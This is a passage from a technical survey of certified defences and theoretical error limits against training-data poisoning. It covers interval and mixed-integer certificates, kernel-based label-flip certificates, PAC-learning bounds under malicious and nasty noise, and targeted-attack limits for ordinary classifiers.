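On the electricity data, where the task was to predict a number, the bounds remained informative even when the attacker could slightly alter every training example. Wider or deeper networks gave looser bounds, and a higher learning rate made the bounds worsen faster. Simple attacks on the same model moved its parameters much less than the bounds allowed. The bounds may be loose or the attacks weak, but the widening in the one-parameter example suggests that loose bounds explain at least part of the gap.

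### Solving each step exactly

Intervals also lose information inside a single step. Lorenz and colleagues give the example of a small network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 2. Its output is

$$-\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)+\max(0,\,x_1-x_2).$$

The first maximum lies between 0 and 4 and the second between 0 and 2, so interval arithmetic puts the output between −4 and 2. But $x_1-x_2$ never exceeds $x_1+x_2$, so the output is never positive.

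Their method, MIBP-CERT, keeps such connections by writing a whole training step as a mixed-integer bilinear programme. This is an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers and some constraints multiply two unknowns. The products appear because the attacker may have influenced both the inputs and the parameters that multiply them. The whole-number unknowns indicate which side of each maximum applies. A solver then finds the smallest and largest value each parameter can have after the step by solving two optimisation problems per parameter.

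In principle, one could link the programmes for all the steps, but Lorenz and colleagues found that this took too much computation. They keep only the interval for each parameter after every step and start the next step from those intervals. In the one-parameter example, this would give the true range in the last column of the table, because the interval loses no information when there is only one parameter.

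The experiments tested small networks against an attacker who can change every feature of every training example by up to a set amount. Two-Moons is an artificial dataset of two interlocking half circles, Iris contains measurements of flowers, and the breast-cancer dataset contains measurements of tumours. The interval method in the table is FullCert, earlier work by the same researchers.

| Dataset | Largest change per feature | Certified accuracy with intervals | With MIBP-CERT |
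|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Moons | 0.001 | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| Two-Moons | 0.01 | 71.5% | 81.4% |
| Iris, two classes | 0.1 | 88% | 100% |
| Iris, two classes | 0.3 | 20% | 40% |
| Breast cancer | 0.001 | 83% | 94% |
| Breast cancer | 0.01 | 38% | 51% |

AGT certified 69.0% on Two-Moons at the larger budget. The methods hardly differ when the attacker can change very little, but solving each step exactly helps more as the changes get larger. The computation also grows quickly. In the first two training steps, the solver explored 4 branches with batches of 10 and changes of up to 0.01, but 174,552 branches with batches of 100 and changes of up to 0.1.

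MIBP-CERT can also deal with unintentional errors, because the constraints can take many forms. Lorenz and colleagues trained a model on a health survey of 714 people over 50, some of whom had not answered every question. 95.8% of the model's predictions would have stayed the same whatever the missing answers were. If respondents might have rated their mental health one level too high, 91.5% would have stayed the same. The model was right only 56.3% of the time, so many of these stable predictions were wrong.

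### How much accuracy is lost between steps?

*Abstract Gradient Training* extends AGT from intervals to tighter descriptions of the region, and measures how much computation each one needs. Its test case is small enough to check by brute force. An SVM with ten parameters is trained on 128 points for 14 steps, and the attacker flips one label. The total width is the sum of the widths of the ten final intervals.

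| Method | Total width | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Exact within each step | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| Exact within blocks of five steps | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact over all 14 steps | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Retraining the model with each of the 128 possible flips confirmed the last row: for every parameter, one flip reached the lower limit and another reached the upper. The true total is therefore 15.3, and solving each step exactly still gave a total 13 times as large. Most of the excess came from giving each parameter its own interval after every step, which discards the relations between parameters. This loss matters far more with ten parameters than in the one-parameter example.

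Solving all the steps together was also faster than solving them in blocks of five, probably because the first step starts from known parameters, while each later block starts from a wide range of possible values. This speed advantage would not hold for larger problems, because the complete programme needs a copy of all the parameters for every step.

### Poisoning, training and testing in one programme

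The exact method of Sosnin and colleagues (2026) adds the test set to the same programme, so the solver can search directly for the attack that causes the most errors. For label flips, the programme has three parts.

1. An unknown $s_i$ equals 1 if the attacker flips label $i$ and 0 otherwise. The constraint $\sum_i s_i\le n$ enforces the budget.
2. For every training step, equations connect the labels to the losses, the losses to the gradients, and the gradients to the next parameters.
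3. For every test example, an unknown equal to 0 or 1 records the final model's prediction. The solver maximises the number of wrong predictions.

The hinge loss in the second part needs a whole-number unknown because it is a maximum. Let $r$ be 1 minus the margin, so that the loss is $\ell=\max(0,r)$, and suppose $r$ is known to lie between $L$ and $U$, with $L\le 0\le U$. The programme adds an unknown $h$ that is either 0 or 1, with the constraints

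$$r\le\ell\le r-L(1-h),\qquad 0\le\ell\le Uh.$$

If $h=1$, the first constraint forces $\ell=r$. If $h=0$, the second forces $\ell=0$, which is possible only when $r$ is not positive. AGT, the interval method, can supply the limits $L$ and $U$ for the exact method. Narrower limits make the problem easier to solve.

A feasible solution is any choice of values that satisfies all the constraints. It describes a working attack by specifying which labels to flip, which model the defender will then learn, and how many test examples that model gets wrong. The solver also maintains a dual bound, a number of errors that no feasible solution can exceed. It computes this bound by relaxing the constraints, for instance by allowing $s_i$ to be a fraction, and tightens it by fixing more and more of the whole-number unknowns.

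Suppose the solver stops after an hour with an attack that causes 9 errors on 40 test points and a dual bound of 14. The true worst case is between 9 and 14 errors, so the defender can already guarantee an accuracy of 26 out of 40, or 65%. If the two numbers are equal, the attack is the worst possible and the certificate is exact.

This combination has so far worked only on very small problems. The 2026 experiments used only linear models. Iris had 80 training points with four features. Halfmoons, a dataset of the same kind as Two-Moons, had 100 points with nine features. The limit mentioned earlier, fewer than six label flips for a proof within an hour, comes from Halfmoons.

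There are about 75 million ways to flip five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion ways to flip six. The researchers also wrote a search program that retrains the model for many combinations at once, and it could check every combination of up to about four flips. At this scale, the solver therefore handles only slightly more label flips than brute force. Its main advantage is against attackers who replace whole examples, because brute force cannot try infinitely many replacements. On Iris, the experiments included an attacker who could replace eight of the 80 points with any others in the permitted range.

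The faster methods, AGT and MIBP-CERT, certified an accuracy of 0% in all of these experiments. The researchers attribute this to the small datasets. A few poisoned examples make up a large share of each small batch, so the intervals quickly become too wide to give a useful guarantee.

An exact solution can also show how the worst attack works. On a dataset of 320 diabetes patients, the attacker could shift 50 of the labels, which measured disease progression, by up to 0.5. The solver found an attack that made the training loss oscillate instead of settling. This attack exploits the training steps, so an analysis that considers only the best-fitting model, as the minimax bound does, would miss it.

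### Networks so wide that training has a formula

Step-by-step analysis becomes unnecessary if a formula gives the outcome of training. For extremely wide networks, such a formula exists. It uses the neural tangent kernel, defined for two inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ as

$$Q_{ij}=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\langle\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i),\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_j)\rangle\big],$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network's output and the average runs over the random starting parameters. The kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for the other. As the layers become infinitely wide, training with a suitable loss gives the same result as an SVM that uses $Q$ to compare inputs. With labels $+1$ and $-1$, the prediction for a test input $t$ is then the sign of

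$$\sum_i\alpha_i\,y_i\,Q_{ti},$$

and each weight $\alpha_i$ lies between 0 and a constant $C$. A small $C$ corresponds to strong regularisation.

An attacker who flips labels may change the SVM's weights but not its kernel, which depends only on the inputs. LabelCert, the exact method from *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, replaces SVM training with the conditions that the optimal weights must satisfy. This turns the attacker's two-level problem into a single mixed-integer linear programme. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses the same reformulation against attackers who alter features and therefore the kernel.

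Mohgaonkar and colleagues found a case in which the programme is unnecessary. If $C$ is so small that

$$C\,\sum_j|Q_{ij}|\le1\quad\text{for every training example } i,$$

every weight equals $C$, whatever the labels are. The SVM chooses its weights to minimise a function whose derivative with respect to $\alpha_i$ is $\sum_j y_iy_j\alpha_jQ_{ij}-1$. Since no weight exceeds $C$, this derivative is at most $C\sum_j|Q_{ij}|-1$, which is never positive. Raising $\alpha_i$ therefore never makes the solution worse, and all the weights can go up to $C$.

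The prediction is then the sign of $\sum_iy_iQ_{ti}$, and flipping a label reverses the sign of one term. The best attack flips the labels with the largest contributions first. If five examples contribute 3, 3, 2, 1 and −2, the total is 7. Flipping the first label lowers it to 1, and also flipping the second lowers it to −5 and changes the prediction, so the exact certificate is one flip.

This makes exact certificates possible for tens of thousands of examples instead of a few hundred. On CIFAR-10, a single model trained on all the labels still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 flipped labels (2%), whereas Levine and Feizi's vote among 1,000 models cannot certify more than 500. On MNIST-1-7, a single model of a related type kept a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a budget where the best vote among such models had a certified accuracy of zero.

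These results depend on two idealisations. The CIFAR-10 model had one hidden layer with no non-linear function, and it worked on features that another network had learned from clean images. The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a network whose narrowest layer has $w$ neurons, the difference in output is, with high probability, at most a constant times $\ln w/\sqrt w$. Increasing $w$ from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces this limit only about sixfold.

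### Decision trees

*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) applies the idea of enclosing every possible training outcome to decision trees. A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether an email contains a certain word, and then assigns it the most common label among the training examples with the same results.

Suppose 100 training emails have the same answers to a decision tree's questions as a new email, 80 of them are spam, and an attacker may have inserted up to 20 of the 100. Even if the attacker inserted 20 spam emails, 60 of the 80 genuine emails are spam, so the tree would still classify the new email as spam without the inserted ones. The attacker may also have influenced which questions the tree asks, so the proof has to follow every question that could have been the best choice without the inserted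 emails. It certifies the prediction if all these paths lead to the same classification.

### Fixed seeds, known data and adaptive attackers

AGT, MIBP-CERT and the exact programme all assume that training starts from the same parameters with and without the attack, reads the examples in the same order, and uses the same learning rate and batch size. A certificate therefore applies to one random seed. A poisoned example must also replace the original in its batch, because the proof would no longer apply if an inserted example pushed all the later ones into different batches. Defenders can drop the fixed order by taking the worst case over the whole dataset instead of each batch, but this makes the bounds looser. If a defender tunes the learning rate on the received data, the attacker can also influence training through that choice, which the bounds don't cover.

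The calculations start from a clean dataset and cover every poisoned version an attacker could make of it, so measuring the possible damage requires clean data. If the data may already be poisoned, a defender can still certify that predictions are stable, as with voting, because the region computed from the received data also contains the model that training on clean data would have produced.

Under these assumptions, an attacker gains little by watching the model during training, because with a fixed seed, someone who knows the clean data and the training procedure can work out the effect of any attack in advance. AGT treats every batch separately, so it also covers an attacker who poisons up to $n$ different examples in each batch after seeing the current model. But its intervals keep widening as training continues, so it is poorly suited to systems that never stop learning. The steady-state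 bound of Bose and colleagues, described with the minimax calculation, suits such systems better because it does not grow with the number of steps.

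## What is the lowest error any learner can guarantee?

Each bound described so far applies to a particular way of training, so a weak guarantee may only mean that the defence is weak. Learning theorists ask how low an error the best possible learner could guarantee against a given share of poison, with unlimited data and computing time. Their answers are short formulas, several of which they found only in 2025 and 2026.

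### Learning with and without an attacker

The formulas come from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) compares the learner to a small child with a picture book, whom an adult tells which pictures show a dog. The learner receives examples $(x,f(x))$, where $x$ is drawn at random from an unknown distribution and $f$ is an unknown target function. The learner knows only that $f$ belongs to a given class, such as the linear classifiers. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it must output a classifier that is wrong on at most a share $\alpha$ of new inputs.

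Both tolerances are necessary because the learner may draw an unrepresentative sample, and rare inputs may never appear in training. With clean data, a learner can make $\alpha$ and $\delta$ arbitrarily small by using more examples, provided that the class has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, straight lines can separate three points at the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so linear classifiers in the plane have $d=3$. With $m$ features, they have $d=m+1$. The number of examples a learner needs grows roughly in proportion to $d$.

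Poisoning stops the error from shrinking to zero, however much data the learner has. Theorists mostly study two kinds of attacker and write $\eta$ for the attacker's share of the whole training set.

- **Malicious noise**, from a 1985 paper by Valiant. Each training example independently has probability $\eta$ of belonging to the attacker, who can then choose any input and any label.
- **Nasty noise**, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced in 2002. The attacker sees the complete clean sample, chooses about $\eta n$ of its $n$ examples and replaces them with anything.

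Malicious noise resembles an attack that only adds data, because chance decides which genuine examples are missing. Under nasty noise, the attacker can also remove the genuine examples that are most useful to the learner.

### Two hypotheses and one heavy point

The limits come from cases where two different target functions lead to identical training data. Suppose the attacker controls $\eta=10\%$ of the data through nasty noise, and two possible targets, $f_0$ and $f_1$, disagree only on one input, $x^*$, which makes up 20% of the distribution. Among 1,000 training examples, about 200 are copies of $x^*$, all with the same label. The attacker flips 100 of these labels. The training set then contains $x^*$ about 100 times with each label, whichever target is true, and more data would not change the even split.

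A deterministic classifier must give $x^*$ one fixed label. If the true target gives $x^*$ the other label, the classifier is wrong on 20% of all inputs, or $2\eta$. A randomised classifier can choose the label by a fair coin toss each time $x^*$ appears, which makes its expected error 10% under either target.

For malicious noise, the same argument works with a slightly rarer input. Of 1,000 training examples, about 900 are clean. If $x^*$ makes up one ninth of the distribution, about 100 of the clean examples are copies of it, and the attacker can make the other 100 training examples copies of it with the opposite label. The limit for deterministic classifiers is therefore one ninth, or $\eta/(1-\eta)$ in general. This is the budget $\epsilon$ defined earlier, which counts poison as a fraction of the clean data, so an attacker who adds 3% poison can force an error of 3% in the worst case.

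Deterministic learners can reach both limits by choosing the classifier in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. The target function contradicts at most the attacker's $\eta n$ examples, so the chosen classifier $h$ makes no more than $\eta n$ training mistakes either. Under malicious noise, even if all these mistakes fall on the $(1-\eta)n$ clean examples, the error there is at most $\eta/(1-\eta)$. Under nasty noise, $h$ may also be wrong on the $\eta n$ examples that the attacker removed, which gives $2\eta$. With enough data, the error on the clean sample is close to the error on new inputs for every classifier in the class. (Finding the classifier with the fewest mistakes can take far too long in practice, which the next section takes up.)

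### What randomness gains

Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, worked out how much randomised classifiers can improve on these limits. For malicious noise, the lowest possible error is half the deterministic one:

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

The coin toss at $x^*$ shows that no learner can do better. In 1999, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues asked whether a learner could reach this limit with a reasonable amount of data. They came within 6/7 of the deterministic limit themselves. Blanc's learner needs on the order of $d/\alpha^2$ examples to get within $\alpha$ of the optimum.

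The learner looks for a randomised classifier $h$ that satisfies a condition for every classifier $c$ in the class. On the training examples that $c$ fits, the expected number of mistakes by $h$ must be at most half the number of examples that $c$ does not fit. Let $c$ be the true target. It fits all the clean examples, so the only examples it can fail to fit are the attacker's, of which there are at most $\eta n$. The expected number of mistakes by $h$ on the $(1-\eta)n$ clean examples is therefore at most $\eta n/2$, and dividing by $(1-\eta)n$ gives the formula above. The learner does not need to know which examples are clean, because the condition covers every possible target.

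To find such an $h$, the learner builds a weighted mixture of classifiers from the class, adding in each round the classifier against which the current $h$ fails the test most badly. For a new input, $h$ usually draws seven classifiers from the mixture and takes their majority vote, but with probability 3/19 it draws only one and uses its label. Suppose classifiers holding 60% of the mixture's weight label an email as spam. To pass the test, $h$ should label it as not spam between 25% and 33% of the time, and this rule does so about 31% of the time. Always using a single draw would do so 40% of the time, which is too often, and a weighted vote of the whole mixture would always label the email as spam.

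Blanc proves that a learner cannot reach the randomised limits by picking at random among classifiers in the class, even with unlimited data. A majority vote of seven linear classifiers is generally not a linear classifier, so the best guarantee requires a more flexible model than the target.

A deterministic classifier can do about as well as a randomised one if no single input makes up much of the distribution. The defender makes the random choice once for each input and keeps the result, and the errors average out over the many inputs. Most collections of photographs meet this condition because exact repeats are rare, but a spam filter may not, since it may receive thousands of copies of one message.

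### Why nasty noise costs more

Against nasty noise, the same learner guarantees an error of $1.5\eta$, because it makes at most $\eta n/2$ expected mistakes on the examples the attacker left alone and may be wrong on all $\eta n$ the attacker removed.

Blanc also shows that no learner can improve on this without knowing the distribution of inputs. Suppose again that $\eta=10\%$, and that inputs A and B each make up 10% of the distribution, with many rare inputs making up the rest. The attacker removes copies of A until it is about as common as any rare input, and gives the remaining copies the wrong label. The attacker then replaces the removed examples with wrongly labelled copies of B, so that B has equal numbers of right and wrong labels.

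The learner can only guess at B, which adds 5 percentage points to the error. It also gets A wrong, because A now looks like any other rare input and the labels of the rare inputs are nearly all correct. Distrusting all of those labels would cause much more error. The total error is 15%, apart from a small correction that vanishes as the number of rare inputs grows.

This attack fails if the learner knows that A should make up 10% of the data. Blanc proves that a learner can then achieve an error of $\eta$. For each candidate target, the learner estimates how many examples the attacker must have changed, counting both labels that contradict the candidate and inputs that occur more often than they should. It then chooses a classifier that disagrees with each candidate by no more than that candidate's estimate. The learner can do this with a trustworthy collection of unlabelled inputs, but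 the collection must be somewhat larger than the labelled training set. No efficient method is known, even for a defender who could quickly find the classifier with the fewest training mistakes.

The table gives the limits at $\eta=10\%$. The last row covers an attacker who can change labels but not inputs.

| Attack | Deterministic classifier | Randomised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | $\eta/(1-\eta)$ = 11.1% | $\tfrac12\eta/(1-\eta)$ = 5.6% |
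| Nasty noise, input distribution unknown | $2\eta$ = 20% | $1.5\eta$ = 15% |
| Nasty noise, input distribution known | $2\eta$ = 20% | $\eta$ = 10% |
| Changed labels only | $2\eta$ = 20% | $\eta$ = 10% |

Choosing the classifier with the fewest training mistakes is optimal in every row of the deterministic column. Blanc shows that no single learner reaches the randomised limits for both malicious noise and changed labels, so a defender who wants the best guarantee must choose in advance which of the two attacks to prepare for.

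Survey articles sometimes state the limit for malicious noise as the share of poison at which an error of $\alpha$ becomes unachievable. This threshold is $2\alpha/(1+2\alpha)$, usually written with $\epsilon$ in place of $\alpha$. It comes from setting the randomised limit, $\tfrac12\eta/(1-\eta)$, equal to $\alpha$ and solving for $\eta$. For a target error of 5%, the threshold is 9.1% poison. A deterministic classifier can guarantee 5% error only up to $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, or 4.8% poison.

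All these limits describe the hardest distribution, and real data can be much easier. At $\epsilon=0.3$, the deterministic limit for malicious noise is 30%, yet Steinhardt and colleagues certified an error of at most 7% on MNIST-1-7 with a filter that knew the true class centres. The results are compatible because no single image makes up 30% of that dataset. The limits also assume that some classifier in the class is perfect on clean data, which is not true of linear classifiers on IMDB.

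### Is replacing data worse than adding it?

Nasty noise is at least as hard to resist as malicious noise, but until recently nobody had compared the two in general for learners with limited computing time. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the answer depends on whether the learner has to work for every input distribution.

If the learner must work for every input distribution, malicious and nasty noise are nearly equivalent. An efficient learner with error $\alpha$ under malicious noise can be turned into an efficient learner with error of about $\alpha(1-\eta)+\eta$ under nasty noise. Roughly, the examples the attacker leaves alone look like a sample from a slightly different distribution, which the original learner can handle by assumption. The extra $\eta$ covers the inputs the attacker removed. Inserting the limits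 for malicious noise into this formula gives $2\eta$ for deterministic classifiers and $1.5\eta$ for randomised ones, the same values as in the table.

For a learner designed for one known distribution, the gap between malicious and nasty noise can be arbitrarily large. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Blanc and colleagues construct tasks that an efficient learner can solve with high accuracy under malicious noise, while no efficient learner reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at a thousandth, or any other fixed fraction, of the rate. These tasks were built for the proof, and ordinary data may not behave this way. Still, a defender cannot assume that an efficient method that tolerates added examples will also tolerate a smaller number of replacements.

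The gap is much smaller for learners that ignore contradictory pairs (the same input appearing twice with opposite labels). If such a learner withstands malicious noise at some rate, an efficient learner exists that withstands nasty noise at just under half that rate. Other learners may treat contradictory pairs as evidence of tampering, which is less reliable when the attacker can choose which genuine examples to remove.

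### Attacks on one chosen input

The limits above concern the total error after one attack. For targeted attacks, the corresponding measure is the probability that, for a random clean training set and a random test input, changing at most $\eta n$ training examples can make the learner misclassify that input. This equals the average share of test inputs for which even an exact certificate could not guarantee a correct prediction.

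*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proves that the lowest achievable error is of order $d\eta$ when the class contains a perfect classifier. The VC dimension $d$ matters because the attacker can aim the entire corrupted fraction $\eta$ of the training data at whichever test input comes up.

Suppose a class can label 100 inputs in every possible way, as in the earlier task with unrelated labels. Let 99 of them have a probability of 0.05% each, and let the last one have the rest. A training set of 100,000 examples then contains about 50 copies of each of the 99 inputs. An attacker with $\eta=0.1\%$ can change 100 examples, enough to relabel every copy of any one of these inputs. The learner can then only guess its label. The 99 inputs make up about 5% of the distribution, so the targeted error is at least about 2.5%. An attacker who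 must choose one poisoned set for all inputs can do this to only about two of the 99, and the limit from the table is 0.2%.

Hanneke and colleagues prove the positive result with a vote among separately trained models, as in DPA. They divide the training set into about $7\eta n$ parts. The attacker can change at most $\eta n$ examples, and so can affect only about one part in seven. The vote can therefore fail only if a substantial fraction of the other models are wrong without any attack. Each model learns from about $1/(7\eta)$ clean examples, and with a suitable algorithm its expected error is at most $7d\eta$. The vote's targeted error is then at most $42d\eta$. This learner is deterministic, and even a learner with secret random choices cannot improve on the order $d\eta$. The result agrees with the Lethal Dose Conjecture, since learning a class takes on the order of $d$ examples.

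However, the constants leave a wide gap between the bounds. Hanneke and colleagues prove a lower bound of $d\eta/32$ (up to a maximum of 1%), which is more than 1,300 times smaller than the upper bound of $42d\eta$. In the example with 100 inputs, the upper bound is 4.2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. It would guarantee a targeted error below 50% only if the attacker's budget were below 12 examples in 100,000. The theory establishes how the error grows with $d$ and $\eta$, but the certificates of a trained ensemble are far more informative about a particular dataset.

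A vote among linear classifiers is usually not linear, which makes it harder to interpret. Hanneke and colleagues also construct a learner that always outputs a single linear classifier and guarantees an error of order $d^3\eta$. It is still unknown whether a single linear classifier can match the order $d\eta$.

### When no classifier is perfect

Targeted attacks are much more powerful when even the best classifier in the class makes some mistakes on clean data, as is the case on most real datasets. Suppose, for example, that every training example is a toss of the same coin and the learner has to predict the next toss. The attacker sees the next toss in advance and may change some of the training tosses.

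Suppose the coin is fair, the learner sees 10,000 tosses, and it predicts whichever side came up more often. The number of heads falls within 150 of 5,000 in 99.7% of samples. The attacker can almost always produce the wrong majority by changing at most 151 tosses, or about 1.5%. The learner's error rises from 50% to nearly 100%.

Other deterministic rules have the same weakness. Any reasonable learner predicts tails for a coin that always lands tails and heads for one that always lands heads, so its prediction must switch at some bias in between. Near that bias, an attacker can produce either prediction with a few changes. Hanneke and colleagues proved that an attacker can therefore force any deterministic learner to make at least twice as many errors as the best classifier in the class. They also found a deterministic learner whose error is at most a constant times that of the best classifier,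 plus a term of order $d\eta$.

Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) showed in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that randomised learners avoid this multiplication of the error. These learners can guarantee an excess error, the amount by which their error exceeds that of the best classifier, of order $\sqrt{d\eta}$ apart from logarithmic factors, which is the lowest any learner can guarantee.

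For the coin, a learner can achieve this by drawing a random subsample of about $1/\eta$ tosses and predicting its majority. With $\eta=1\%$, the subsample has 100 tosses and contains one altered toss on average. One toss rarely decides the result, since even a fair coin gives exactly 50 heads only 8% of the time. The subsample is also large enough to show which way a coin leans if it is far from fair. Altered tosses and sampling variation each add error of order $\sqrt\eta$, here about 10%.

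To see why no learner can do much better, let $F(p)$ be the probability that the learner predicts heads after training on clean tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. A good learner should usually predict tails at $p=40\%$ and heads at $p=60\%$, so suppose $F$ rises from 10% to 90% between these points. If we divide the interval into ten steps of two percentage points, $F$ must rise by at least 8 percentage points in one of them.

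The attacker picks a coin in the middle of that step. By altering about 1% of the tosses, the attacker can make the training data look like tosses of a coin at either end of the step. If the next toss is heads, the attacker chooses the end where the learner predicts heads less often, and if it is tails, the other end. This adds at least 3 percentage points to the error of the best possible prediction. For a general $\eta$, the interval has width of order $\sqrt\eta$ and each step has width $2\eta$, so the increase is of order $\sqrt\eta$.

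A class with VC dimension $d$ can represent $d$ separate coins. If each coin accounts for a fraction $1/d$ of the examples, an attacker who can alter a fraction $\eta$ of all examples can target one coin and alter a fraction $d\eta$ of its tosses. This raises the lower bound from $\sqrt\eta$ to $\sqrt{d\eta}$. The proof draws each coin's bias independently at random, so the learner cannot infer one from the others.

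With $d=10$ and $\eta=0.1\%$, $d\eta$ is 1% and $\sqrt{d\eta}$ is 10%, so the attacker can cause about ten times as much excess error when there is no perfect classifier, ignoring constants. More data does not help. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that for every learner there is one fixed distribution on which the attacker can cause an excess error of order $\sqrt{d\eta}$ at infinitely many sample sizes.

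For general classes, their learner picks a classifier $h$ at random with probability proportional to $e^{-tL(h)}$, where $L(h)$ is the share of training examples that $h$ gets wrong and $t$ sets how strongly the choice favours accurate classifiers. Changing a share $\eta$ of the examples changes every $L(h)$ by at most $\eta$, and so each probability by a factor of at most $e^{2t\eta}$. Group privacy provides the same kind of stability. A larger $t$ makes the learner more accurate on clean data but easier to influence, and choosing $t$ to best balance these effects gives the square root.

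The learner's random choices do not have to be secret. Chornomaz and colleagues convert any randomised learner into one that draws a single number $r$ between 0 and 1 and predicts heads whenever $r$ is below the original learner's probability of heads. An attacker gains nothing by knowing $r$, because the best attack for every $r$ is to push that probability as far as possible towards the wrong answer. Publishing a fixed $r$ for all time would not give the same protection, because the coin's bias could then lie near the learner's switching point, either by chance or because an attacker influenced the distribution.

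### Small changes that cause almost certain failure

The number of heads in $m$ fair tosses typically varies by about $\sqrt m$, which is why so few changes can reverse a majority. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) uses a generalisation of this fact to attack any deterministic learner. If a learner trained on $m$ random examples has a small probability of misclassifying a chosen input, an attacker can raise that probability to nearly 1 by replacing on the order of $\sqrt m$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The replacements can all have correct labels.

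The proof relies on concentration of measure. Consider the set of all clean training sets that lead to the mistake. If this set has a probability that is not extremely small, almost every other training set differs from some member of it in only a few examples. The attacker finds the nearest member and makes the necessary replacements. A standard result, McDiarmid's inequality, implies that

$$\sqrt{\frac m2}\left(\sqrt{\ln\frac1q}+\sqrt{\ln\frac1\beta}\right)$$

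replacements are enough to raise the probability of failure from $q$ to at least $1-\beta$. With a million training examples, about 3,000 replacements raise it from 1% to 99%. Starting from one in a million takes only about 4,100.

These numbers are consistent with the guarantees for voting, which protect most test inputs against a fixed share of poison. The attack works only on inputs that the learner would sometimes get wrong after clean training, and the theorem does not limit how many such inputs there are. Hanneke and colleagues make the same point about such attacks in general. If a learner's average error is 0.1%, at most 10% of inputs can be misclassified in 1% or more of training runs.

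A good learner can also make the failure probability $q$ of most inputs far smaller than one in a million. In a vote among many models, an error on an easy input requires half the models to be wrong at once, and the probability of this falls exponentially as the number of models grows. If $q=e^{-0.02m}$, the formula gives at least $0.1m$ replacements, a tenth of the training set, so the attack is no longer small. The positive result is also consistent with the attack's small budget. Replacing $\sqrt m$ examples means $\eta=1/\sqrt m$, so the share of vulnerable inputs is at most of order $d/\sqrt m$, which shrinks as the training set grows. These few inputs can thus be almost defenceless while the rest are safe. The experiments by Xu and colleagues are consistent with this, since photographs that a clean network classified inconsistently were easier targets.

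### Certifying that a prediction is correct

Voting certificates guarantee that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) defines a stronger guarantee. For each test input, the learner outputs a label and a level $\eta$. The label is correct if the target function is in the learner's hypothesis class and the attacker changed at most a share $\eta$ of the training set.

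The learner considers every classifier in the class that contradicts at most a share $\eta$ of the training data. If the attacker altered no more than that share, the true target must be among them, because it contradicts only altered examples. If all these classifiers then agree on the test input, their answer must be correct.

Suppose 1,000 clean training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the target labels everything above 0.5 as positive. The class contains every threshold rule of this form. A rule that labels a test input of 0.6 as negative needs a threshold of at least 0.6, so it contradicts the roughly 100 clean examples between 0.5 and 0.6. The answer "positive" is therefore certain to be correct if the attacker changed fewer than 100 examples. For a test input of 0.51, the same guarantee holds only up to about nine changes.

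An attacker can reduce these levels but cannot make the learner confidently wrong within the stated budget. With 50 changes, the attacker can relabel half of the examples between 0.5 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.6 then contradicts only 50 examples, so the learner can no longer certify the input 0.6 at a budget of 50. In general, if all classifiers that contradict at most $2\eta$ of the clean sample agree on an input, that input keeps its certificate at level $\eta$ under every attack of size $\eta$. If one of these classifiers disagrees with the target on the input, the attacker can alter the data until both fit equally well, as in the argument with $f_0$ and $f_1$. Balcan and colleagues prove that their learner is optimal in that no other could be confident on more inputs.

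The guarantee depends heavily on the class of classifiers assumed to contain the true target. A smaller class gives stronger certificates, because fewer classifiers fit the data, but it is more likely to exclude the target. The training data cannot settle whether the target is in the class, because a mistake in the data and a target outside the class can look the same. Dogfish has more features than training images, so a linear classifier can usually fit all its training labels and still give a new image either label. The certified level is therefore zero for nearly every image, although the filters in the earlier experiments protected this dataset fairly well.

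Computing the level can also be difficult. For linear classifiers, it amounts to the label-flip problem that Gupta and colleagues proved to be NP-complete.

Balcan and colleagues extend the method to cases where no classifier in the class is perfect. The attacker can then cause a confident mistake, but only on an input that every low-error classifier in the class gets wrong. The learner would probably have made the same mistake on such inputs without poisoning.

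## Can a practical algorithm come close to those limits?

Choosing the classifier with the fewest training mistakes gives the best guarantee a deterministic learner can have. However, finding the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes on corrupted data is NP-hard. Efficient algorithms with strong guarantees therefore depend on assumptions about the clean inputs. Below, $d$ is the number of features, $\eta$ is still the attacker's share of the data, and $\alpha$ is still the target error.

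### Hard even with a nearly perfect classifier

If some linear classifier fits all the training data, linear programming finds one quickly. Efficient methods still work when the best linear classifier misclassifies a share of order $\ln d/d$ of the examples, about 0.2% for Enron's 5,116 features if we ignore constants. Tiegel (2022) proved in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* that at only slightly higher error rates, no efficient algorithm can guarantee noticeably better results than guessing, even if it may output any kind of classifier. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard, an assumption that much of modern cryptography also relies on. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) had already ruled out efficient algorithms that always stay within a constant factor of the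 best error, under a different assumption.

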